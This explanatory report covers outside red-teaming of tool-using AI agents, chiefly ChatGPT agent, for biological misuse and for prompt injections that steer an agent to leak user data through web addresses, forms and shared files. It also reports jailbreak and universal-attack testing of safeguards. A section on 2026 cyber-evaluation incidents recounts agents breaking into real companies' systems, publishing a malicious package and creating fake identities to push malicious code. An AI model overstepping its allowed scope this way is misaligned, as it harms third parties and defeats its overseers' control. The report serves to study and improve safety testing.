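# External red-teaming of AI agents with tools: testing for biological uplift and data exfiltration

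## What is tested, and who the attacker is

In external red-teaming, people outside a company attack its product, with the company's agreement, to find failures before anyone hostile does. AI companies' products used to be chatbots, and the attackers tried to get forbidden text out of them. Many of the products that testers now receive are agents, which are AI models that act over many steps through tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a user's accounts. Testers of agents have focused particularly on two dangers. A malicious user may get the agent's help towards a biological weapon, and an outsider may trick the agent into leaking the private data of the person it works for.

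The best-documented case is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025. Most of what the public knows about its testing comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the report on tests and safeguards published at release. According to Quick Online Tips' *How to Use ChatGPT Agent (Now ChatGPT Work)* (2026), OpenAI has since retired the product for all users and directs them to ChatGPT Work, which it launched in July 2026. ChatGPT Work has the same kind of tools, and it can also run tasks on a schedule and, in its desktop version, use files and apps on the user's own computer, so the questions that testers asked in 2025 still apply.

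### The anatomy of an agent

ChatGPT agent merged two earlier OpenAI products: deep research, which read large numbers of web pages and wrote reports, and Operator, which clicked and typed in a remote browser. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* lists its tools. A visual browser works with web pages through their graphical interface, as a person does, and a text browser handles simpler queries. A terminal lets the agent run code. Connectors let it read or change data in outside services, such as a mailbox or a cloud drive. The user can also log the agent into a website, where it then acts through the user's account.

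Suppose a user asks such an agent to find a venue for a company dinner and send an enquiry to the best candidate. The possible dates are in an email thread, and the budget is in a spreadsheet on a cloud drive. The user's request and the developer's standing instructions are the only text in the job that comes from someone the agent should obey.

The agent first uses the connectors to open the email thread and the spreadsheet. This brings private data into its context, the text the model works from when it chooses its next step. The same step also brings in outside text, because other people wrote the emails and anyone who knows the user's address can send one.

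Next the agent searches the web and reads the pages of several restaurants, all written by strangers. Opening a page also sends a request to whoever runs the site, and the web address in that request can carry data. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives the example of an API key, a password that software uses, which an attacker could try to get the model to include in an address. OpenAI reduced this risk for deep research by forbidding it to construct or visit arbitrary addresses. An agent that has to fill in forms on sites the user chooses needs more freedom than that.

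One restaurant offers its prices as a file. The agent downloads the file, sorts the figures in the terminal and views the result in the browser. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* quotes OpenAI describing a very similar sequence to reporters at the launch. The file is another piece of outside text. The terminal could have been another way for data to leave, but at launch OpenAI restricted its network access to fetching images and certain datasets.

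Finally, the agent opens the booking site, where the user has an account, and fills in the enquiry form. This sends the user's name, telephone number and plans to a third party, as the user wanted. OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before steps like this, sending an email or completing a purchase. If the agent also records the choice in the spreadsheet, everyone who shares that file can read it.

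Outside text reached the agents through emails, web pages and a downloaded file. Data left, or could have left, through web addresses, forms, messages and edits to a shared document. Ordinary tasks use these same channels, so a developer cannot close them without breaking the product. An agent can also leak data through them while completing its task. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, said in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that a test checking only whether the agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake made along the way.

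### The malicious user and the hijacked agent

In the biological test, the attacker is the user, who wants the agent's knowledge and whatever it can find or work out with its tools. The victims would be members of the public who have never used the product.

In the exfiltration test, the user is the victim. Data exfiltration means that private data is sent somewhere its owner did not approve. The user asks the agent for something harmless, like the restaurant booking. The attacker has no access to the conversation, so they write something the agent is likely to read.

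A jailbreak is a user input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone has planted in content the agent reads, meant to override the user's request. Usage is looser in practice. OpenAI, for example, applies the label "prompt injection hijacking" to a test in which the hostile instruction comes from the user and conflicts with the system's own instructions. It is therefore safer to classify an attack by who wrote the hostile text and whom it could harm than by its label.

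OpenAI's summary of the product's risks has separate entries for prompt injections and for users who ask for harmful tasks. It also has an entry for mistakes, since an agent can leak data without an attacker, for instance by typing personal details that the user did not expect to share into an online form. OpenAI staff tried eight tasks with a high risk of such a mistake, and the agent passed all eight, though such a small test offers only limited reassurance.

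Prompt injections and malicious users call for different defences because the user's role is different. During a prompt injection, the user can help stop the attack, since a confirmation request gives them a chance to notice that the agent is about to email a stranger. A malicious user would simply approve the request. OpenAI accordingly lists confirmations as a defence against injections and mistakes, but not against harmful requests. For harmful requests it does list Watch Mode, which pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user stops paying attention, though it is hard to see how this helps when the user is the one who wants the harm.

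The two tests overlap in places. OpenAI also considered account takeover and agent hijacking in its analysis of biological misuse, which someone might use to get biological help through another person's agent. The tests still need different people, different access and different scoring methods.

Biological testers must be able to judge whether an answer would work in a laboratory, because a fluent, detailed but wrong protocol will fool anyone who can't. OpenAI therefore turned to specialist organisations and people with doctorates relevant to biosafety. For prompt injection, it engaged several cybersecurity organisations, whose staff know how web pages, sessions and permissions fit together. Unlike the biologists, who don't need a mailbox for their tests, exfiltration testers can do little without the complete product, test accounts containing private data, and a web page or message they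 control.

Scoring an exfiltration attempt is fairly simple in principle, because records of the agent's traffic can show whether the data reached the wrong place. One success may be enough to ruin a user. Biological harm builds up more slowly. According to OpenAI's analysis, an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, so a single bad answer matters less than a method that works every time. Testers call a method that works across a whole class of forbidden requests a universal jailbreak. They grade the model's answers with a rubric that states which content counts as dangerous and how dangerous it is.

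The rubric's underlying question is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do towards a biological threat with the AI than with other available resources. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, an article about a chemistry test, instead defines uplift as the assistance a model gives beyond the person's existing knowledge. A fact that the person didn't know but could have found with any search engine counts as uplift under FedScoop's definition, but not under the first.

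The public record also covers the biological tests much more fully than the prompt-injection red-teaming. OpenAI devotes many pages to the biological tests and names most of the organisations that took part. It describes the prompt-injection red-teaming in a few sentences, without naming any organisation, and withholds the attacks to avoid guiding later attackers. That reason is sensible, but the lack of detail makes it harder for outsiders to judge the work.

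### What tools add to the danger

A chatbot can answer questions about biology, but an agent can also search for obscure papers, combine what it finds, write code and try out design software. Early evidence that browsing helps a malicious user came from outside biology. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that, during tests of deep research, an external red teamer used it to identify the social media and communication channels of a group with a record of promoting violence. In biology, SecureBio's testers saw better performance from ChatGPT agent than from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on tasks that benefit from consulting many sources, and little change on tasks that gain little from doing so.

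Tools matter more fundamentally for exfiltration, because a model cannot leak private data unless it has access to that data and a way to send it. OpenAI said that a prompt injection in deep research could cause a wrong answer or the loss of data. For ChatGPT agent, it added actions that the user did not intend, and it warned that the impact could be greater than in earlier launches because the agent has access to more tools at once.

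### Ability and safeguards

A tester who sees only a refusal cannot tell whether the model is unable to help or unwilling. The difference matters because a jailbreak may get help from a model that is able but unwilling. Developers therefore test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, to see what the model can do. OpenAI used one for much of its biological assessment of ChatGPT agent, but cautioned that even these results are a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more capability.

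The safeguards are all the measures meant to keep a model's abilities from causing harm: refusal training, classifiers that screen text, monitors, account bans and limits on the product. To test them, red teamers need the agent with its safeguards switched on, as close as possible to what customers will get. Such a test can find weaknesses in the safeguards, but finding none is poor evidence that the model lacks the harmful ability.

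Comparing a model before and after safety training gives an idea of how much the training contributes. OpenAI did this for deep research, using attacks that tried to plant a random location in the final answer. On text alone, the attacks succeeded in 7 of 200 samples (3.5 per cent) before the training and 1 of 197 (0.51 per cent) after it. On material that included images, they succeeded in 5 of 27 samples (18.52 per cent) before and 1 of 38 (2.63 per cent) after. Both rates fell, but the image figures rest on very few samples, and OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those in its test set.

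The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American non-profit that co-convenes a working group on biological evaluations, divides the field more finely. An evaluation may examine the underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, or how access to AI changes what people can do. NTI adds that none of these measures biological risk directly. Risk also depends on who would make the attempt and what skill and equipment they would have, which no software test can determine.

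### Who does the testing

Internal testers know the system and can see all of it, but they work for the company that wants to release it. External testers bring a new perspective and expertise the company lacks. They are only partly independent, because the developer decides what they may see and, as the Associated Press noted, can dispense with their evaluations. OpenAI had internal and external testers work on prompt injection in parallel.

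Several organisations recur in this work. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, develops the Claude models and sells its own agent, Claude Cowork. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, writes difficult laboratory and virology tests for AI models. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, looked for ways around ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards. The security company Gray Swan tests agents against prompt injection, partly through public competitions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, evaluates advanced models and attacks their safeguards.

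Its American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and has since changed its name twice. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the change as a move away from the word "safety" that left the main duties more or less intact. It was called CAISI when it tested ChatGPT agent. By the autumn of 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

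NIST has given the centre the task of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. On 24 November, the centre released a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until 22 February.

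## Setting the scope: threat model, product version and access

Before a red team can test for biological misuse or data theft, someone has to decide which attacker the testers should imitate, what that attacker wants, which version of the product the testers will attack and how much they may know about it. The developer makes most of these decisions, and each one limits what the results can show.

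### From a threat model to a rubric

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and where the product could help them. OpenAI developed its biological threat model for ChatGPT agent with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, including some from SecureBio. They began with the harms a highly capable model might cause, then worked through the steps an attacker would have to complete, the weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that the attacker might exploit, and possible countermeasures. They focused on plausible scenarios in which AI played a central part and the harm passed a certain threshold.

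This work produced two main pathways. In the first, a novice uses the model to acquire or create a known biological threat and deploy it. This danger defines "High" biological capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model needs extra safeguards. In the second, an expert uses the model to create, modify and deploy a known threat. The High threshold covers only novices, but the specialists were also worried about experts, and OpenAI decided to guard against both before launch.

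Testers may judge the same answer differently depending on which pathway they have in mind. A terse answer that assumes years of laboratory practice may be useless to a novice but save an expert a week of work. A long explanation with one wrong detail could ruin a novice's attempt, but an expert might spot and correct the mistake.

OpenAI and outside experts then mapped the stages by which an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and collected dozens of techniques for those stages. They called a step critical if it met three conditions. The attacker must need the step, so that failing at it would seriously delay or end the attempt. The step must be common to several types of attacker, such as states, terrorist groups and lone individuals. AI must play a central part in completing it. AI also helps with a semi-critical step, but some attackers could do without that step.

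These definitions help testers spend their limited time where a refusal would matter most. They also depend on what AI can do at the time of writing, because a step doesn't count as critical if current models give little help with it, however necessary it is. OpenAI acknowledged that its analysis rests on assumptions about attackers and technology, and said it would revisit them if, for example, models became unexpectedly capable or the regulation of commercial laboratories changed.

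The threat model also shaped OpenAI's categories of biological content. "Biological weaponization" covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as advice on evading the screening of DNA orders. "High risk dual use biology" covers help that would meaningfully advance work on a self-replicating biological agent, even though it might also serve vaccine research. "Low risk dual use biology" includes general scientific explanations. OpenAI used these categories to train the model and build its monitors.

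The red teamers received rubrics that reflected the weaponisation routes in the threat model. Each tester chose one rubric and tried to get the highest possible score, and a subject expert guided the scoring. Testers could submit several conversations together if they thought the combination was unsafe, which matters because an attacker can spread a dangerous request over many innocent-looking questions. OpenAI compared the scores with internal thresholds for biological risk.

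A rubric makes results from different testers comparable, but a dangerous answer that its writers did not foresee may score nothing. OpenAI partly addressed this by letting testers flag other conversations for review. OpenAI built its detailed sequence around a respiratory virus, but its test of novices asked about abrin, a plant toxin, and anthrax, a bacterial disease. These threats require different materials and skills, so a reassuring result for one is only weak evidence about the others. Outsiders can't check how well the rubrics cover the critical steps because OpenAI keeps its full safeguards report internal.

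### Defining a leak

OpenAI has not published a similarly detailed threat model for data exfiltration, but its tests and product limits show several of the choices that anyone writing such a brief needs to make.

The first choice is whether the attack targets data already in the agent's context or data the agent would have to fetch, a distinction OpenAI's tests make. In the dinner example, an attack on data in the context would target the email thread the agent had opened to find the dates. An attack on data outside it might send the agent back to the mailbox to look for a bank statement. This second kind of attack can reach everything in the account, but it requires more steps that the user never asked for, which gives the defences more chances to detect it.

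The brief must also list the open routes through which data could leave the system. At launch, OpenAI disabled ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that a prompt injection could not extract data saved from earlier conversations. It also restricted the terminal's network access, and said it might revisit both limits. A test of that version could reveal little about leaks through memory or an unrestricted terminal. If a developer reopens a route after testing, the earlier results no longer cover the product.

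Testers also need to decide when a leak has occurred. Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent open the mailbox, copy a private message and start typing it into a stranger's form. Testers could record a failure when the agent opens the mailbox, when it types the message or when the message reaches the stranger. Recording a failure as soon as the agent follows the planted instruction measures the model's resistance. If testers count only data that arrives, they measure the whole product, including a monitor that may block the form and a user who may refuse to confirm it. OpenAI's published prompt injection scores measure only the model's behaviour, and the company notes that they do not test its full set of defences.

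The brief for a prompt-injection test should also state whether a leak counts if the user gave uninformed consent. In OpenAI's small test of accidental sharing, the agent passed if it did not share sensitive data by mistake and without the user's confirmation. That standard is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker may try to make a harmful request look routine enough for a busy user to approve.

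### Which version to attack

The same agent can fail one test and pass another because the testers received different versions of it. The table compares the main configurations.

| Configuration | What a test can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model with tools | What the model can do when it does not refuse, as a lower bound | Whether a customer could get the same help from the product |
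| Safety-trained model with classifiers off | Whether training alone makes the model refuse a request or ignore an injection | Whether the complete product would stop the attack, or how much ability the refusals hide |
| One safeguard on its own, such as a monitor | Which harmful content that safeguard misses | Whether an attacker could get the content past the other safeguards |
| Pre-release product with its current safeguards | Whether an attack gets through the whole system, including gaps between its parts | What the model could do without safeguards, or how the final version will behave after further changes |
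| Released product | What a customer or outside attacker could achieve on that date | Which safeguard stopped a failed attack, unless the developer shares its records |

OpenAI had ChatGPT agent tested in several of these configurations. SecureBio and a group of invited experts worked with the helpful-only version because they were measuring ability. Red teamers looking for jailbreaks used a pre-release version of the web product that had safety training and early versions of the monitors. CAISI received early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released product.

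A result can be hard to interpret if the version tested does not suit the question. OpenAI says SecureBio's assessment used the helpful-only agent, but also that two of SecureBio's virologists focused partly on the agent's "willingness to answer high-risk queries". If they too had the helpful-only version, their observations about willingness would be weak evidence of how the finished product responds to the same queries.

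Developers must also decide whether to leave the tools on. Many capability tests try to measure whether a model can work through a problem, but an agent with a browser may find the answer online. OpenAI calls this contamination, because the score then overstates the model's ability to reason. A malicious user wouldn't care whether the agent worked out the answer or looked it up. But testers with a browsing agent need to check where its answers came from, because a method found in an obscure paper would help such a user and the published answers to a test would not.

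### Privileged access

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, with far more access than a customer would have. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the institute received prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, the company's internal policy on biological misuse and the chain of thought of its safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off selected protections during testing, including the system that bans accounts.

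Each of these speeds up the search for flaws. A monitor's chain of thought is the text it generates while deciding whether to block something. Testers who can read it may learn which part of a failed attempt led to the block, while an ordinary attacker sees only that the attempt failed. The policy document shows which kinds of help the company permits and which it forbids. Switching off one protection lets testers examine another that it would otherwise hide, and without bans they can keep trying after the system has flagged them many times.

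The two teams met roughly once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they repeated the process. OpenAI sometimes built a special configuration to follow up on a result. Anthropic also credited close contact between technical teams in its account of working with the British and American government testers.

However, OpenAI pointed out that some of the flaws found this way would be very hard for a real attacker to reach. By the end of the exercise, it said, finding an attack that worked against the full system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. Someone without UK AISI's exemption from bans would probably have lost their account before finding one.

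This argument is reasonable, but it applies to finding an attack, which can be much harder than using one. If a skilled attacker publishes a universal jailbreak, other people can copy it without triggering the flags that its development triggered. OpenAI also lists abuse through multiple accounts as a weakness an attacker might exploit, and banning one account does not end such an attempt. Testers with privileged access should therefore report both whether an attack works and what they needed to find it. They can also repeat the finished attack from an ordinary account to show whether using it requires privileged access.

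A developer can give testers deep access and still control the scope. In the safeguard tests OpenAI described when it launched the agent, OpenAI supplied the biological queries that UK AISI and CAISI tried to get answered. Fixed queries make it easier to tell whether a patch has worked, but they cannot reveal a dangerous request the developer didn't consider.

Some evaluators have since obtained broader terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October 2026 that six employees of the non-profit METR had received office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic had also approached other evaluators,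 including SecureBio, and planned to sort them into three levels by their access and publication terms.

### When the product changes during the test

SecureBio encountered a different problem while evaluating ChatGPT agent. It had selected ten questions from each of two private tests, one on practical work with dangerous human pathogens and the other on general molecular biology. In each set, five were questions that OpenAI's earlier o3 model usually got wrong, and five were controls that o3 always got right.

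During this part of the work, the agent appeared to stop carrying out long chains of searching, reasoning and running code. Instead, it answered after a single reasoning step, usually lasting about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. OpenAI attributes the drop to this change in behaviour but does not explain what caused the change.

The low scores are therefore poor evidence about the agent's biological ability. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the new product was less dangerous than its predecessor, when it may have stopped working as an agent during the tests. The control questions helped, because a model that suddenly fails questions its predecessor always answered correctly probably has a technical problem. Testers can guard against this by asking the developer to keep the same version throughout the evaluation, recording the version with every answer and repeating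 a few control questions each day.

Developers sometimes change the system deliberately during testing. UK AISI did its first rounds of safeguard testing on o3 with an earlier set of protections, and OpenAI patched the system between rounds. Attacks from those rounds also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, so the findings were still useful. It is less safe to assume that an attack that failed on one version will fail on the next, since a new tool or a changed monitor can open a route that did not exist before. When OpenAI released the agent, it said that it had patched the attacks UK AISI found and would share the updated system for further testing, so the public received the product before that round of testing was complete.

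### Keeping the test away from real systems

Rules of engagement specify which systems the testers may attack, what methods they may use and when they must stop. In an agent evaluation, these rules must also cover the agent, because it may act for hours without anyone approving its steps. The testers also need to isolate the agent with technical barriers that keep it away from outside systems even if it ignores its instructions.

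Several incidents in 2026 showed what can happen when either is missing. All of them occurred in cybersecurity evaluations, where the agent's task is to break into a practice system, and none in tests of biological uplift or prompt injection.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own records two days later and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

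Anthropic had told these models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company that built the test environments, had left the connection open. The models therefore did not have to escape from anything to get online. They had to find a hidden piece of data, and their instructions did not limit where they could look. In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database of live records. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it.

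The models had their safety training but lacked the classifiers that accompany the released versions. Anthropic said those classifiers would have blocked the attacks. Evaluators who remove them to measure a model's ability therefore depend much more on isolation, which failed in these tests.

In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its initial search had missed. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, which was that the models attacked real systems because they believed them to be simulated. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Evaluators shouldn't count on an agent to notice that it has left the exercise and stop.

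Detection was also slow. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar criticised Anthropic because an April incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and argued that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident was not discovered until August.

The problem was not confined to Anthropic, because several developers used the same tester. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Meta had also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement reproduced in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in an Irregular test in May, according to Hindustan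 Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. Google said that it had not needed to announce this because the model had stopped itself each time, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). An agent that stopped only after breaking in would still violate a rule against entering outside systems.

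Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the tester's account. The company had checked its fictional names against existing businesses but missed the little-known domain. It usually had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation involving thousands of simulations. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Monitoring was difficult because permitted and forbidden attacks by an agent look much alike. Irregular also traced the problem to a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its three original incidents involved three different scenarios. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* noted that the company had not disclosed the total number of incidents.

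UK AISI's incident had a different cause, because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed it to download tools, and that the developers' cyber classifiers were off so the institute could measure what the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

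That is about 8 per cent of runs, compared with a tiny fraction in Irregular's tests, but the conditions differed too much to conclude much about the models from these rates. Some of UK AISI's task instructions were faulty and led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. UK AISI had not told the agents to avoid attacking outsiders, and it had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation live. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. METR (2026), by contrast, reported in a security update that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

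Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic announced that outside partners had resumed theirs under new rules. The default is now a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and partners must verify the seal before every evaluation. They must also confirm that the task has a solution and state which targets and actions are permitted. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, because a false claim can lead the agent to treat real systems as part of the exercise. A live monitor given the permitted scope should end any run that goes outside it.

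These requirements apply to cyber evaluations, which Anthropic considers unusually likely to produce such behaviour because they reward persistence and run many thousands of times. Their incident rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would cause harm in a biological or exfiltration test, but the same setup errors could occur in any test. Some of the biological tasks that OpenAI's experts tried involved disguising purchases of dangerous materials. An agent with a working browser and an ambiguous brief might contact a real supplier, so a safe version would use a simulated shop and block access to real ones.

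Exfiltration tests are harder to isolate because they need a route by which data can leave. Testers can provide one without exposing real people by filling the accounts with invented data and running both the hostile website and the server that receives the leak. If a realistic test requires the open web, testers should limit which sites the agent can send data to and monitor its traffic live. Before each run, they also need to check that every invented company, address and recipient is fictional, since somebody may have registered the name since the last check.

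## The people and the hours

The day after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, VentureBeat published an account of the testing that combined numbers from three separate exercises and made them look like the work of one team. It said that 16 security researchers with PhDs had 40 hours to attack the product and found seven universal exploits, and it reported 110 attacks. The numbers all come from OpenAI's system card, and none of the three exercises tested prompt injection.

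The 16 testers had doctorates relevant to biosafety and came from OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a group of outside experts the company calls on repeatedly. OpenAI does not say how many hours they worked. They made 110 submissions of conversations they considered unsafe and 69 of conversations they thought were safe but worth a second look. Sixteen of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds, but VentureBeat reported them as 16 of the 110. VentureBeat also described the 110 as ranging from prompt injections to attempts to extract biological information, although the exercise covered only biology.

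FAR.AI did the 40 hours of testing over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses. UK AISI found the seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. Further down, VentureBeat's article credits both organisations with these findings, which contradicts its opening.

The merged version makes the product look much easier to break than the evidence suggests. UK AISI had been working on OpenAI's safeguards since May, with access that no customer has. The merged version implies that it found seven universal exploits in 40 hours, or about one every six hours, so a reader might conclude that a determined criminal could find one in a day. It also hides a gap in the record, because a reader would assume that the 16 "security researchers" had tried to steal data.

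The table separates the exercises with human testers. Its information comes from the system card and OpenAI's later account of its work with the British and American government testers.

| Testers | Expertise | People and time | Version | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Teaming Network | Doctorates relevant to biosafety, and earlier biosafety red-teaming for OpenAI | 16 people; hours undisclosed | Pre-release web product with safety training and early monitors | Can a jailbreak get dangerous biological help past the safeguards? |
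| FAR.AI | AI safety research; individual backgrounds undisclosed | Staff undisclosed; 40 hours over two weeks | ChatGPT agent with safeguards; exact version undisclosed | Can an attack get through every layer of the biological safeguards? |
| UK AISI | AI red-teaming and biosecurity | Staff and hours undisclosed; four rounds, in work that began in May 2025 | Prototype safeguards, at first with o3; also helpful-only models | Does one attack work across a whole class of biological requests? |
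| CAISI | Cybersecurity and the security of AI agents | Staff and hours undisclosed; July 2025 | Early-access version, then the released product | Can an outsider take control of the agent? (CAISI also had access to prototypes for biological safeguard tests.) |
| Several unnamed cybersecurity organisations | Security testing | Number of organisations, staff and hours all undisclosed | Undisclosed | Can planted instructions hijack the agent, for example to leak data? |
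| SecureBio | Biosecurity, including two virologists with 6 and 10 years of laboratory work on dangerous human viruses | Eight people; about 10 hours of manual red-teaming by the virologists; other hours undisclosed | Helpful-only agent | How much can the agent do in difficult or dangerous biology? |
| Invited experts | Biosafety and biosecurity | Seven people; 3 to 5 hours each | Helpful-only agent | Which dangerous tasks can it complete, and what kind of user would benefit? |
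| Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences | Biosecurity and chemistry | Staff and hours undisclosed | Model without safeguards | Can it help to design a new biological threat? |
| Network members without biosafety backgrounds | Red-teaming | Number undisclosed; at least a day of practice and two one-hour quizzes | Pre-release web product | Does the method for testing novices work? |
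| Contractors hired through a vendor | Science and engineering fields other than biology | Number undisclosed; at least a day of practice and two one-hour quizzes | Pre-release web product | Does the agent help a novice answer questions about known threats? |

OpenAI chose prompt injection as one of the two areas for human red-teaming, but the entry for it contains the least information. OpenAI says this work informed its defences throughout product development, which suggests the testing lasted more than a few days. A reader cannot tell whether the organisations spent 50 hours on it or 5,000.

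The stated hours for outside specialists total between 71 and 85: 40 from FAR.AI, about 10 from SecureBio's virologists and 21 to 35 from the invited experts. This sum is uncertain because OpenAI doesn't say whether two people working together for an hour count as one hour or two. The true total must be much higher, because the sum leaves out UK AISI's months of work. The novice test's results include 81 one-hour quizzes in which people could use the agent, which is about as much time as the specialists' stated total.

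OpenAI also published a far larger figure in September 2025, saying that testing of its biological safeguards had taken more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns. This total combines internal and external work, and OpenAI referred readers to the system cards of both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. SC Media, citing an OpenAI spokesperson, also reported about 5,000 hours, but for internal and external red-teaming of GPT-5. CyberScoop quoted a total from the GPT-5 system card of more than 9,000 hours by over 400 external testers and experts, or roughly 22 hours per person, on topics that included violent attacks and prompt injection as well as bioweapons. None of these figures separates out the hours outsiders spent on ChatGPT agent.

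### Choosing the testers

OpenAI has used external red teams since it launched DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company chooses them. Staff consider what they don't yet know about a model and which threats they have in mind, then look for people with the right background. For GPT-4, they gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, they gave more weight to experience with misleading images and social bias. Internal teams usually set the first priorities because they see the early test results, and the outside experts can then add risks that the staff overlooked.

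Testing ChatGPT agent required knowledge of dangerous biology and skill in breaking software, a combination that is hard to find in one person. A virologist can tell whether a protocol would work but may accept a refusal that an experienced attacker would get around. Using a helpful-only model avoids this problem in ability tests, but not in safeguard tests, where the task is to get past the refusal.

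Attackers without biological training have the opposite weakness and may mistake a wrong answer for success. OpenAI's seven experts found that the agent still made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. Someone who had never worked in a laboratory would probably miss them. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because testers will need more knowledge to judge better models' answers.

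UK AISI dealt with both weaknesses by putting red-teaming and biosecurity specialists on the same team. CAISI likewise combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents, and its most serious attack on ChatGPT agent used both conventional security flaws and flaws specific to AI agents.

All 16 members of the Red Teaming Network group had taken part in earlier biosafety exercises on OpenAI's reasoning models. These testers know the product and waste little time on attacks that no longer work. But OpenAI turned difficult prompts from this group into a test set for the model's safety training, so if the same people return with the same habits, the safeguards may block their attacks more reliably than a stranger's. A good campaign would therefore include some newcomers each time.

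Whole organisations also return as testers. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 again lists UK AISI and CAISI, along with Irregular, which tested cyber abilities, and Apollo Research, which tested for deliberate underperformance. Anthropic has looked beyond such specialists in its work on prompt injection. Its June 2026 system card covers external red-teaming and a live bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws.

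The novice contractors reasonably represented an attacker's lack of knowledge, but not an attacker's determination. They had an hour for each quiz, while the attacker in OpenAI's threat model has weeks or months. This gap matters because the invited experts were particularly worried about a resourceful novice who refuses to give up.

Nobody in the table took the role of a user whose agent encounters a prompt injection, although confirmation requests protect users only if they are read carefully. OpenAI measured how often the agent asks for confirmation, but describes no test of whether ordinary people notice that something is wrong before they approve.

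### A few hours or several months

Each invited expert had three to five hours, which was enough to try some tasks and rate the answers. That would be too little for someone developing a jailbreak, who may need many failed attempts to learn how the safeguards react. FAR.AI's 40 hours are a normal working week for one person, but spreading them over two weeks leaves time to think about failures and prepare new attacks. Irregular reported that testers in cybersecurity evaluations often had only two or three days.

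UK AISI had much longer, from May to August, with roughly weekly meetings. The main benefit was that the institute could attack the repaired system and show whether a patch had worked. Testers who report just before launch may never see the repair. The institute's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaborations can achieve more than single pre-release evaluations.

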